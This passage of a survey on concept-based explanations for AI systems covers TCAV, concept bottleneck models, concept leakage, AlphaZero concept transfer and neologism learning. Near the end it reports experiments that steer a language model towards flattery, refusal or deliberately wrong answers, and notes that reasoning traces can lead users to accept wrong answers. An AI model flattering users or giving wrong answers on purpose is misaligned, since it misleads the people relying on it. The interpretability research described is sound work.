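Both differences were statistically significant. Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who did not report looking at the explanation.

This is good evidence that naming the condition helps, but the comparison favoured it. A player who reads that the switch is off has nearly been told the solution, whereas a player who sees a saliency map still has to work out what to do with the highlighted area. Later work suggests that saliency maps may not help at all. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With a different kind of saliency map, they were right 22.5% of the time,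 slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. With videos of the agent in similar situations, they were right 53% of the time.

Towers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. This weakens the first Sokoban study, which measured only what people preferred.

Neither study's participants had supplied the concepts themselves. Before playing, both groups in the second study learned five concepts and took a quiz on them. The results show that people can use concepts that others supplied and the researchers taught them, but not whether a participant would have done better with her own concepts, which is the main idea behind the method. The second study also measured how well people understood the game, not whether they could predict what an AI system would do in it.

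An explanation can also work without a list of concepts. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a network to generate a picture of surroundings in which the agent would have chosen the right action. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and had to identify the change. Those who also saw the generated pictures succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Random guesses would have been right about 6% of the time.

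A picture can show a difference that the user has no word for, so it may help when her list is too short. But she still has to notice the difference and work out whether it matters. When the missing object was not required for the task, only 27% of those with pictures found the cause.

### Symbols as a shared language

Several of the same researchers make a broader case for explanations of this kind in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021). They argue that AI systems should be able to communicate in symbols that people already understand, whether or not the systems use symbols internally. Otherwise people would have to learn the system's representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and videos. They think exchanging raw data would be far too much work for people, and suggest that this may be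 why humans developed symbolic language. People use such language even for mostly physical skills like basketball, where players have names for their moves.

They would still allow pictures and demonstrations, and they want both the person and the system to communicate with the symbols. In one of their systems, a person training an agent can name the objects that matter instead of marking them in every image, and an object detector finds the corresponding areas. They don't expect a system's own abstractions to work as shared symbols, because the system will have formed them for efficiency and a person may find them meaningless.

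Kambhampati and colleagues propose shared databases for particular fields, so that each user doesn't have to supply every concept. For everyday concepts, they consider labels from crowd workers sufficient, because people generally agree on what such words mean. This seems too optimistic, as Marti and colleagues found several versions of concepts as ordinary as "whale". If a classifier is trained on the majority's idea of "faded", the resulting explanation could be wrong in the archivist's sense of the word, and the empty-list signal might not reveal the problem.

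Some useful concepts, such as "bend arm", also can't be recognised from a single moment, so *State2Explanation* (2023) extends the definition of a concept to sequences of situations and actions. Sreedharan and colleagues say their method could use such concepts too, if the classifiers took in the history as well as the current situation.

The main objection is that the system does not reason in these symbols. An agent that jumps over the skull may have no internal representation of "skull on the left". Sreedharan and colleagues can reply that their explanation is about the task. Walking left into a skull fails regardless of how the agent made its decision, so the explanation is still true of the user's own plan. They also prove that a symbolic description exists for any finite set of situations, but their proof relies on a separate concept for each situation, and no user has a vocabulary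 like that.

This reply explains why the user's plan would fail, but it works less well for predicting what the agent will do. If the agent has simply learned to jump at that spot, it would keep jumping after somebody removed the skull, when the user would expect it to walk. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and they acknowledge that where it doesn't, users may trust it more than they should unless somebody separately tests whether its behaviour fits the explanation. The model can also be wrong. In their experiments the model was the game itself, but a robot with a mistaken model of a kitchen could give explanations that fit its model and are still false of the real kitchen.

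Many language models write pages of apparent reasoning before they answer, but this text may not replace a separate symbolic interface. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the text helps the model reach an answer and that users should not treat it as an explanation. They cite a study in which showing people the text, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

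The reasoning text that works best for models may be hard for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. Three of them did best with unedited output from DeepSeek R1. When 100 participants each rated one kind of text, those who read R1's output found it the hardest to follow. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately. That fits the 2021 proposal, but a separate explanation can be easy to read and still describe the model inaccurately. The elimination method offers some protection, because it drops a proposed condition if the action works without it.

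## Finding a user's concept inside a neural network

Sreedharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect their users' concepts in the game, such as a skull on the left. The classifiers could not show whether the agent's own network distinguished that situation from others. Anyone with access to a network's activations can look for the concept there.

### From examples to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, the concept activation vector. The user supplies examples of her concept, which need not come from the network's training data. She doesn't have to define the concept or know anything about machine learning.

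Suppose the form reader has to recognise single digits, and the archivist suspects that fading pushes it towards the answer "1", because a faded 7 can lose its top bar. She picks out some digits from faded forms, and a program adds random digits for comparison. The network processes them all, and the program records the activations in one layer. A real layer has hundreds of units or more, but two are enough to show the method:

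| Digit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| faded | 5 | 4 |
| faded | 6 | 4 |
| faded | 5 | 5 |
| random | 1 | 1 |
| random | 0 | 2 |
| random | 1 | 0 |

Each digit is now a point on a plane. The program trains a linear classifier, which here means finding a straight line that separates the two groups. If a and b are the activations of the two units, the line that leaves the widest gap is

4a + 3b = 19.5

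The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this line, pointing towards the faded digits. Scaled to length 1, it is v = (0.8, 0.6). Moving a point in this direction makes it more "faded" by the classifier's measure.

The next step is to find out whether such a move would change the network's answer. Let h be the network's score for the answer "1". For any image, calculus gives the rate at which h changes as each unit's activation increases slightly. These rates form the gradient, ∇h, and the sensitivity to the concept is

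S = ∇h · v

In other words, the program multiplies each unit's rate by the matching part of v and adds the results. Here are four images of the digit 1:

| Image | Rate for unit 1 | Rate for unit 2 | Sensitivity to "faded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

The final score, called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of the class's images that have a positive sensitivity. Here it is 3/4, or 0.75.

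That figure means little by itself, because any set of pictures produces a direction, even a set with nothing in common. A meaningless set might give (0.6, −0.8), which also scores 0.75 on these four images. Compared with different random digits, the same set might give the opposite direction, which scores 0.25. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random examples each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test eliminated it.

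The score counts only whether a concept raises the output on each image, so a concept that raises it by a tiny amount on every image gets a perfect 1. It also can't be used to tell whether an important concept is missing from the list. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score is better suited to that.

### Checking the directions

To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. A network could therefore learn to go by the object, the caption or both. The researchers found out which by testing the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the object.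 The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

Fifty people then tried to judge from saliency maps whether the object or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better with them.

In two widely used image networks, the method confirmed that stripes matter for recognising zebras and red for recognising fire engines. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. Sometimes a few examples were enough, as when the method used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found that "arms" was the most important concept for dumbbells.

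A direction reflects whatever the examples have in common, which may be more than the user intended. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. If all the archivist's faded forms came from one ministry, her vector might partly represent that ministry's layout. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative version that compares two chosen concepts with each other, rather than one concept with random examples. She could use it to compare faded and crisp forms from the same ministry.

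### One word, several directions

Because the examples define the concept, two people who mean different things by a word can have different vectors for it. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for films in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*. They used a public dataset of 20 million ratings, in which users had also tagged some films with words such as "funny" or "violent". A recommender system learned from the ratings alone to represent each film as a list of numbers. The researchers then looked for directions in the space of those numbers that matched the tags.

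One kind of disagreement arises when two users agree on which of two films is more violent but differ on how violent a film must be to earn the tag. One direction is enough for both users, with a separate threshold for each. To learn such a direction, the program compares only films tagged by the same user. A film she called violent should score higher than one she tagged with something else.

Users can also mean different things by a tag, as when "funny" means slapstick to one and dry political satire to another. No threshold can reconcile these, so the program looks for several directions:

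1. It divides the users of the tag into groups.
2. It learns one direction for each group.
3. It moves each user to the group whose direction best fits her tags.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing, which took at most five rounds.

The program starts with one group and adds more until the fit hardly improves.

To create a test with a known answer, Göpfert and colleagues merged related tags, relabeling "parody" as "funny" for some users and "satire" or "dark humor" as "funny" for others. They also added a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should be unrelated to anyone's taste. The table shows the share of film pairs that the directions ordered correctly with one of the team's training methods.

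| Tag | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| monsters (zombies, ghosts, vampires) | 72% | 89% |
| funny (parody, satire, dark humor) | 71% | 87% |
| intrigue (corruption, conspiracy, politics) | 66% | 83% |
| relationship (family, friendship, love story) | 63% | 84% |
| odd year | 51% | 59% |

The tag in the last row has only one meaning but still gained 8 points, because extra directions can fit noise. The merged tags gained 17 to 21 points, so most of their improvement probably came from separating real differences in meaning. The last row also shows that a network may have no usable direction for a concept irrelevant to its training, even if the concept is clear to people.

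Göpfert and colleagues then used data in which 100 people had compared films they had seen on 60 attributes. Directions learned from the public tags correlated only weakly with these people's judgements on the 36 attributes in both datasets, at 0.20 with one direction per attribute and 0.39 with several. Some of this gain is automatic, because the researchers assigned each person the direction that best fitted that person's comparisons. Directions learned from the comparisons themselves reached 0.52 with one direction and 0.67 with several, with about four meanings per attribute.

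Göpfert and colleagues fitted these vectors to groups because most people had applied too few tags to fit one to each user. This is consistent with Marti and colleagues' finding that people's versions of a concept fall into clusters, but a records office with one clerk and one archivist has too few people to cluster. The office could ask each of them to sort forms to provide examples, and the dumbbell result suggests that a few dozen might be enough. Göpfert and colleagues also ran a test with only simulated users, who asked for "more funny" or "less violent" films, and the recommendations improved. However, in the version based on real films, the simulated users meant by each tag exactly what the system had learned.

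### Readable, used, or a sign of failure

Three claims each need their own test before a direction for "faded" can support the conclusion that the form reader fails on faded forms.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the network. | Train a classifier on the activations and measure its accuracy on new examples. |
| The network uses the concept. | Change the concept, in the activations or in the input, and see whether the output changes. |
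| The concept marks where the network fails. | Compare the network's error rates on cases with and without the concept. |

Kim and colleagues ran the first test at every layer of a network. Classifiers detected colours accurately throughout, and detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. But a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answer. For example, the activations may contain information about the paper the ink is printed on, even if the form reader's output never depends on it.

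TCAV is an imperfect version of the second test. It moves the activations in a direction that may represent several related concepts at once, and the result may not correspond to any real form. Where possible, printing the same form with paler ink and scanning it again would be more convincing. The caption experiment could settle the question because the researchers could remove the captions.

Even a concept that the network uses may not mark its failures. The form reader might read both typed and handwritten forms well because it relies heavily on the difference between them. A concept that the network doesn't represent can also mark its failures. For example, if the network has never represented the glare from plastic sleeves, it might treat the glare as ink and misread the forms. "In a plastic sleeve" would then be an excellent warning, but a search of the activations might not find it.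 The office has to check the system's output against correct answers to learn where it fails.

Error counts and TCAV work well together in a medical example from Kim and colleagues. A network graded diabetic damage to the retina from 0 to 4, and the error counts showed that it often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). TCAV suggested a possible reason, because it gave a fairly high score for grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

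### Networks built around named concepts

If a network might not use the concepts that people can read from it, one solution is to build a network that has to. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into a score for each named concept, and the second part, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone:

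prediction = f(g(x))

They tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The model graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 with a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Limiting the model to named concepts therefore reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, but both tasks had rich lists of concepts that experts already used.

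A user can also correct a concept score and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers replaced two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues point out that in an ordinary network, even if a combination of units predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to change that concept alone. Reading concepts from an ordinary network was also less accurate, with an average concept error of 9% on the birds instead of 3%.

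The bottleneck can also make a network rely less on irrelevant features. In one experiment, each bird species appeared against its own kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to produce this improvement.

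The main drawback is that someone must label the concepts in the training data, so the developer has to choose the vocabulary before any user arrives. A clerk whose concepts are not in that vocabulary is no better off than with an ordinary network.

### When a concept score carries something else

The bottleneck works as an explanation only if the score for "faded" contains information about fading and nothing else. Suppose a bottleneck version of the form reader gives faded forms in pencil a score of 0.91 and faded forms in ink a score of 0.93. A reader would take both scores to mean "faded", but the second part of the network can learn to use the small difference to tell pencil from ink and base its answer on that. Researchers call this concept leakage.

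Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it, and Y the correct answer to the task. I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Leakage about the task occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

so the representation tells more about the answer than the concept itself does. A representation can also leak information about other concepts.

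*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an extreme case. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always false, so they can't help, yet a model may predict better from continuous scores for them than from yes-or-no values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same pattern with concepts designed to be uninformative. Continuous scores gave high accuracy, but rounding them to yes or no reduced it to about 50%, the same as guessing.

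*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding, the seemingly obvious remedy for leakage, as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. *Promises and Pitfalls* suggests that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concept values take.

Ordinary tests may not reveal leakage, because a leaking model can perform very well and its concept scores can be accurate. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it predict "male". Researchers have therefore devised tests for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concept values. If the true values allow at most 75% and the model reaches 85%, the extra 10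 points come from leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts so that their names lose their meaning. A model that depends on the meaning should then do no better than chance. An earlier design that gets its concepts without human labels failed this test badly, because its final part predicted the answer from the continuous scores. The paper's new model showed no sign of this leakage.

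However, a model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer directly from the image rather than from its concepts. Its scores for "faded" could be free of leakage and still have no effect on its output.

### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models often need some leakage, which most researchers treat as a fault. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On this view, it is better to let the extra information through but keep it separate from the named concepts. During training, the developer replaces the concept scores with their true values and penalises any errors that remain. This encourages the model to use the named concepts as far as possible and other units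 for the rest.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird task with only 22 concepts, comparing a model that used the concepts alone with one that had 500 additional unlabelled units. The model with extra units identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for the concept-only model, and recognised the concepts about as well. For each species, the five units it weighted most heavily included, on average, 4.3 of the concept-only model's top five concepts. Two concept-only models trained from different starting points shared 4.5 of their top five. Without the special training, the model with extra units matched only 2.0.

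Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures give no reason to call the leaking model less interpretable. But measuring the five largest weights ignores the other units, whose small contributions can add up. They must have done so here, because the extra units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. A user who knew all 22 concept values for a bird could work out the concept-only model's answer, even a wrong one, but not the leaking model's.

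Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions in concepts if the list of concepts is incomplete. This seems true of the correct answers but not of the concept-only model's own answers. Still, few people would choose a system that gets half the birds wrong just because its mistakes are easier to follow. A leaking model may be acceptable for a statement of limits if its developer measures how often it fails for each concept and doesn't present the concept scores as the whole reason for its answers.

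### Starting from the network

Concept activation vectors start with a user's concept and look for a matching direction. Sparse autoencoders work the other way round. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The list of directions d is long, but for any one input nearly all the weights f are zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or "feature", will then respond to a single concept. The method needs no vocabulary in advance, so it can find patterns that no user thought to ask about.

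People still have to name the features, usually by looking at what activates them. Of the three claims, such a name is evidence only for the claim that people can read the concept from the network. Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by steering, which means increasing or reducing the feature. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work in which steering produced targeted changes in language models' behaviour. This kind of research treats leakage as unavoidable and tries to confine it to known places. None of this ensures that a feature will match a particular user's concept. The clerk's "old" might be spread across several features or not be represented by any of them.

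Other methods name a network's existing units, as La Rosa and Gilpin's did with the shop-window unit. Earlier versions needed pictures in which people had marked every object by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin instead used an AI model that can outline whatever a phrase describes, so the names can now come from a user's own list. A name can combine up to three concepts, as in "(cat and white) or dog".

On 512 units of a network that recognises places, the average overlap was 0.21 with the AI model's outlines and 0.22 with human markings for the weakest range of activity, and 0.08 and 0.07 for the strongest. The automatic outlines therefore did about as well as human markings on this measure. However, they depend on how the AI model applies the word "faded", which may differ from how the user applies it.

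### How much depends on the examples

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested several assumptions that all these methods share. To explain a network in concepts, researchers need a set of pictures with the concepts labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two such sets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that recognises 365 kinds of places.

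The explanations differed greatly between the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. In one method, a simple model predicts the network's answer from the concepts in a picture. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, dog was among the top concepts only with Pascal, where 12% of pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

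About half of the 123 individual units tested also received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). One was labeled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other. Only 7 of the 69 units in the supplement responded strongly to both of their labels, so units that respond to two unrelated things explain few of the differences.

The researchers compared concept activation vectors from two sets of examples for 32 concepts. The vectors from both sets recognised their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Two directions can both detect "rock" but have different effects on the output when the activations move along them, so a TCAV score may depend on whose pictures of rocks the researcher used.

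Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to the ones the network was trained on. To check whether a set is similar enough, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce the network's original answers on that set. The retrained layer reproduced the answers for 76% of the ADE20k pictures and 64% of the Pascal ones. A short list of concepts is unlikely to reproduce more of the answers than the network's own features did. For the records office, this means taking example forms from the boxes that the system will read.

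### Concepts that are harder than the answer

An explanation such as "it is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network recognised the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this, because many concepts seem harder for a network to learn than the classes they explain. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on a standard image network's features, then scored both concepts and classes on average precision, adjusted for how common each one is. Average precision is higher when the true cases rank near the top. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the places they explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

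One method explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The network's score for bathrooms was 43%, and its scores for the five concepts ranged from 40% for toilets to 10% for screen doors. For all ten places the researchers examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the place itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the networks were trained to recognise the places and species, while each concept had only a simple classifier on top of features learned for another purpose. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted the same 112 bird concepts well after training on them, although the task was easier because the labels had been simplified so that all birds of a species shared the same concepts. Even so, a concept can be learnable but absent from a network that had no reason to learn it.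 The result is a good reason to doubt an explanation whose concepts the network can barely detect, since those concepts may merely correlate with the answer.

### How many concepts people can handle

Some methods use very long lists of concepts. One that labels units uses 1,197, and the bird bottleneck has 112. To find out how many concepts people can manage, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw photographs of places and an explanation based on 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were in the photograph, and the page used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible places. They then chose the place they thought the network had predicted. A further group saw ten example pictures for each place and no concepts.

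| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 72% | 61% | 57% | – |
| Correct prediction of the network's answer | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| Median time per photograph | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |

The researchers calculated accuracy for the concept groups by assuming that people chose the place with the highest score. They had picked photographs for which the explanation was right, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have got every answer right. People got about a third of the answers wrong because they made mistakes recognising ordinary objects. As a result, the concepts were barely more useful than example pictures, which took less time.

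In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each would be correct. Most chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for that number is weak, because predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody made predictions with 64. The study better supports using as few concepts as are needed, since extra concepts took participants more time without making their predictions more accurate.

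The participants did not choose the concepts, which came from the labels in an existing set of pictures. People might make fewer mistakes with concepts they use every day. The archivist has probably had more practice spotting faded forms than most people have had checking photographs for sconces.

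## Teaching people concepts they lack

When no concept in a user's vocabulary fits the system's errors, somebody has to add one. Sometimes she already knows the right concept and just didn't list it, but adding one that is new to her is much harder.

### Asking what differs

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a procedure for the easier case. It begins when the system has ruled out every concept on the user's list:

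1. The system shows her the situation in which the action failed, next to one in which it works.
2. It asks her for a concept that is present in the second and absent from the first.
3. It shows her more situations in which the action works, and she checks that the concept is present in each.
4. If she finds one without it, she suggests another concept. Otherwise the system continues until it has enough evidence.

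Suppose the form reader misreads one old, handwritten form and copies another correctly. The clerk notices that the second has a stamp, but she drops that explanation when the reader correctly copies a form without one. She then says that she would have to carry the first form to the window to read it, but not the other two. The same distinction predicts which of the next twenty forms the reader gets wrong, so she already had the concept she needed.

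Sreedharan and colleagues recommend choosing successes that closely resemble the failure, so the user has fewer differences to consider. One weakness of the procedure is that it compares every success with the same single failure. If the harbour master filled in only the misread form, "not in the harbour master's writing" would pass every check by coincidence. Showing the user several failures would make such coincidences less likely.

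A system would have to teach the user any concept they have never had and find an intuitive label for it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for doing this.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts behind AlphaZero's plans.

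For a given position, the search produces a preferred continuation and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept is more strongly present in the preferred one, and that a direction in the network's activations represents it. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a worse one. They looked for a vector v such that

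v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Many vectors satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero. The all-zero vector must be excluded because it always satisfies the condition. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first tried the approach on concepts that chess players already have. The 2023 version of their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that vectors for the different pieces held for 95 to 99% of new positions, depending on the layer. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so the network uses at least some of these vectors.

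To find new concepts, they took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. Most of the resulting vectors were useless, and two filters removed them:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions that illustrate the concept, trained on some of those positions. It then had to do better on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
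- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the directions found in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those found in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty filter shows only that a pattern is less typical of the human games in the sample. Players may already know the idea but seldom use it.

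Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part. All four are grandmasters who have held world championship titles. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage, but never saw a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

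| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed the bishop where it would provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that it was later worth giving up White's queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two afterwards.

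### What four experts can show

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. There were eight rises, three zeros and two falls, and whole-number changes in that pattern that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to explain by chance alone, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

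It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or simply started looking for stranger moves after studying a dozen of AlphaZero's continuations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves anyway. A control group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then solving the same final puzzles.

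The researchers did make this comparison with neural networks. Networks trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than networks trained on random positions. But the concept-trained networks also improved on random positions, so even a lesson about one concept can teach something more general. The same may be true of the grandmasters.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. To predict AlphaZero, someone needs only to recognise its move, even if she would never play it herself.

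Nobody can say exactly what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe the one with the bishop as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, and admit that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) compares interpreting black boxes to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and can't be sure whether the word means a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or something else. Four chess positions likewise fit many concepts. This matters to a user only if those concepts lead to different answers in cases she will meet, and new puzzles are a reasonable way to test whether they do.

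These concepts concern what AlphaZero does well. One could teach a system's limits by contrasting its successes with its failures in the same way, but Schut and colleagues did not try this. They chose world-class players because they expected the concepts to be just within such players' reach. Low contrast is a far easier idea than a strategic queen sacrifice, so a clerk might be able to learn it from examples without special talent.

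### Why coin a word?

The grandmasters learned without any new words, but Hewitt and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that understanding AI will require new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

One of their reasons is that lasting words, such as "doomscroll", are specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. An account of every computation in a network is likewise too detailed, and a test score is too coarse.

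Advocates of new words also hope they will prevent false familiarity. A user told that a system has trouble with "confusing" forms will assume this means the forms that confuse her. If the label is "zorn forms", she has to look at examples to learn what it means. This protection may not last, because people tend to attach meanings to new words quickly, and everyone in the office could soon take "zorn" to mean "confusing".

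*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly says that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. It adds that developing a vocabulary includes finding out how different users understand the terms.

### Adding a word to a language model

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one embedding for a new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They append a request such as "Give me a zorn answer" to ordinary questions and adjust the new embedding until the model's answers resemble the examples they supply, so the word's meaning comes only from those examples.

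They used the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT and 700 questions. A stronger model wrote answers that showed each of seven concepts, such as brevity or flattery. To measure success, they calculated

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the example answers − usual score)

When the concept was brevity, the model's usual answers averaged 787 words and the examples averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of that gap, so answers using it averaged about 55 words.

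They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word and for descriptions of what it meant. Another model condensed the descriptions into a single instruction. Because the model might invent a fluent description, they checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. If the description is right, the model should behave in much the same way.

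| Concept | Gap closed by new word | By long description | By best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The check catches some bad descriptions, such as the one for frequent use of "like". But it tests how the words affect a model, which can differ from what they mean to a person. In an earlier trial with a new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" passes the check reasonably well, yet nobody reading it would expect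 a short answer. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

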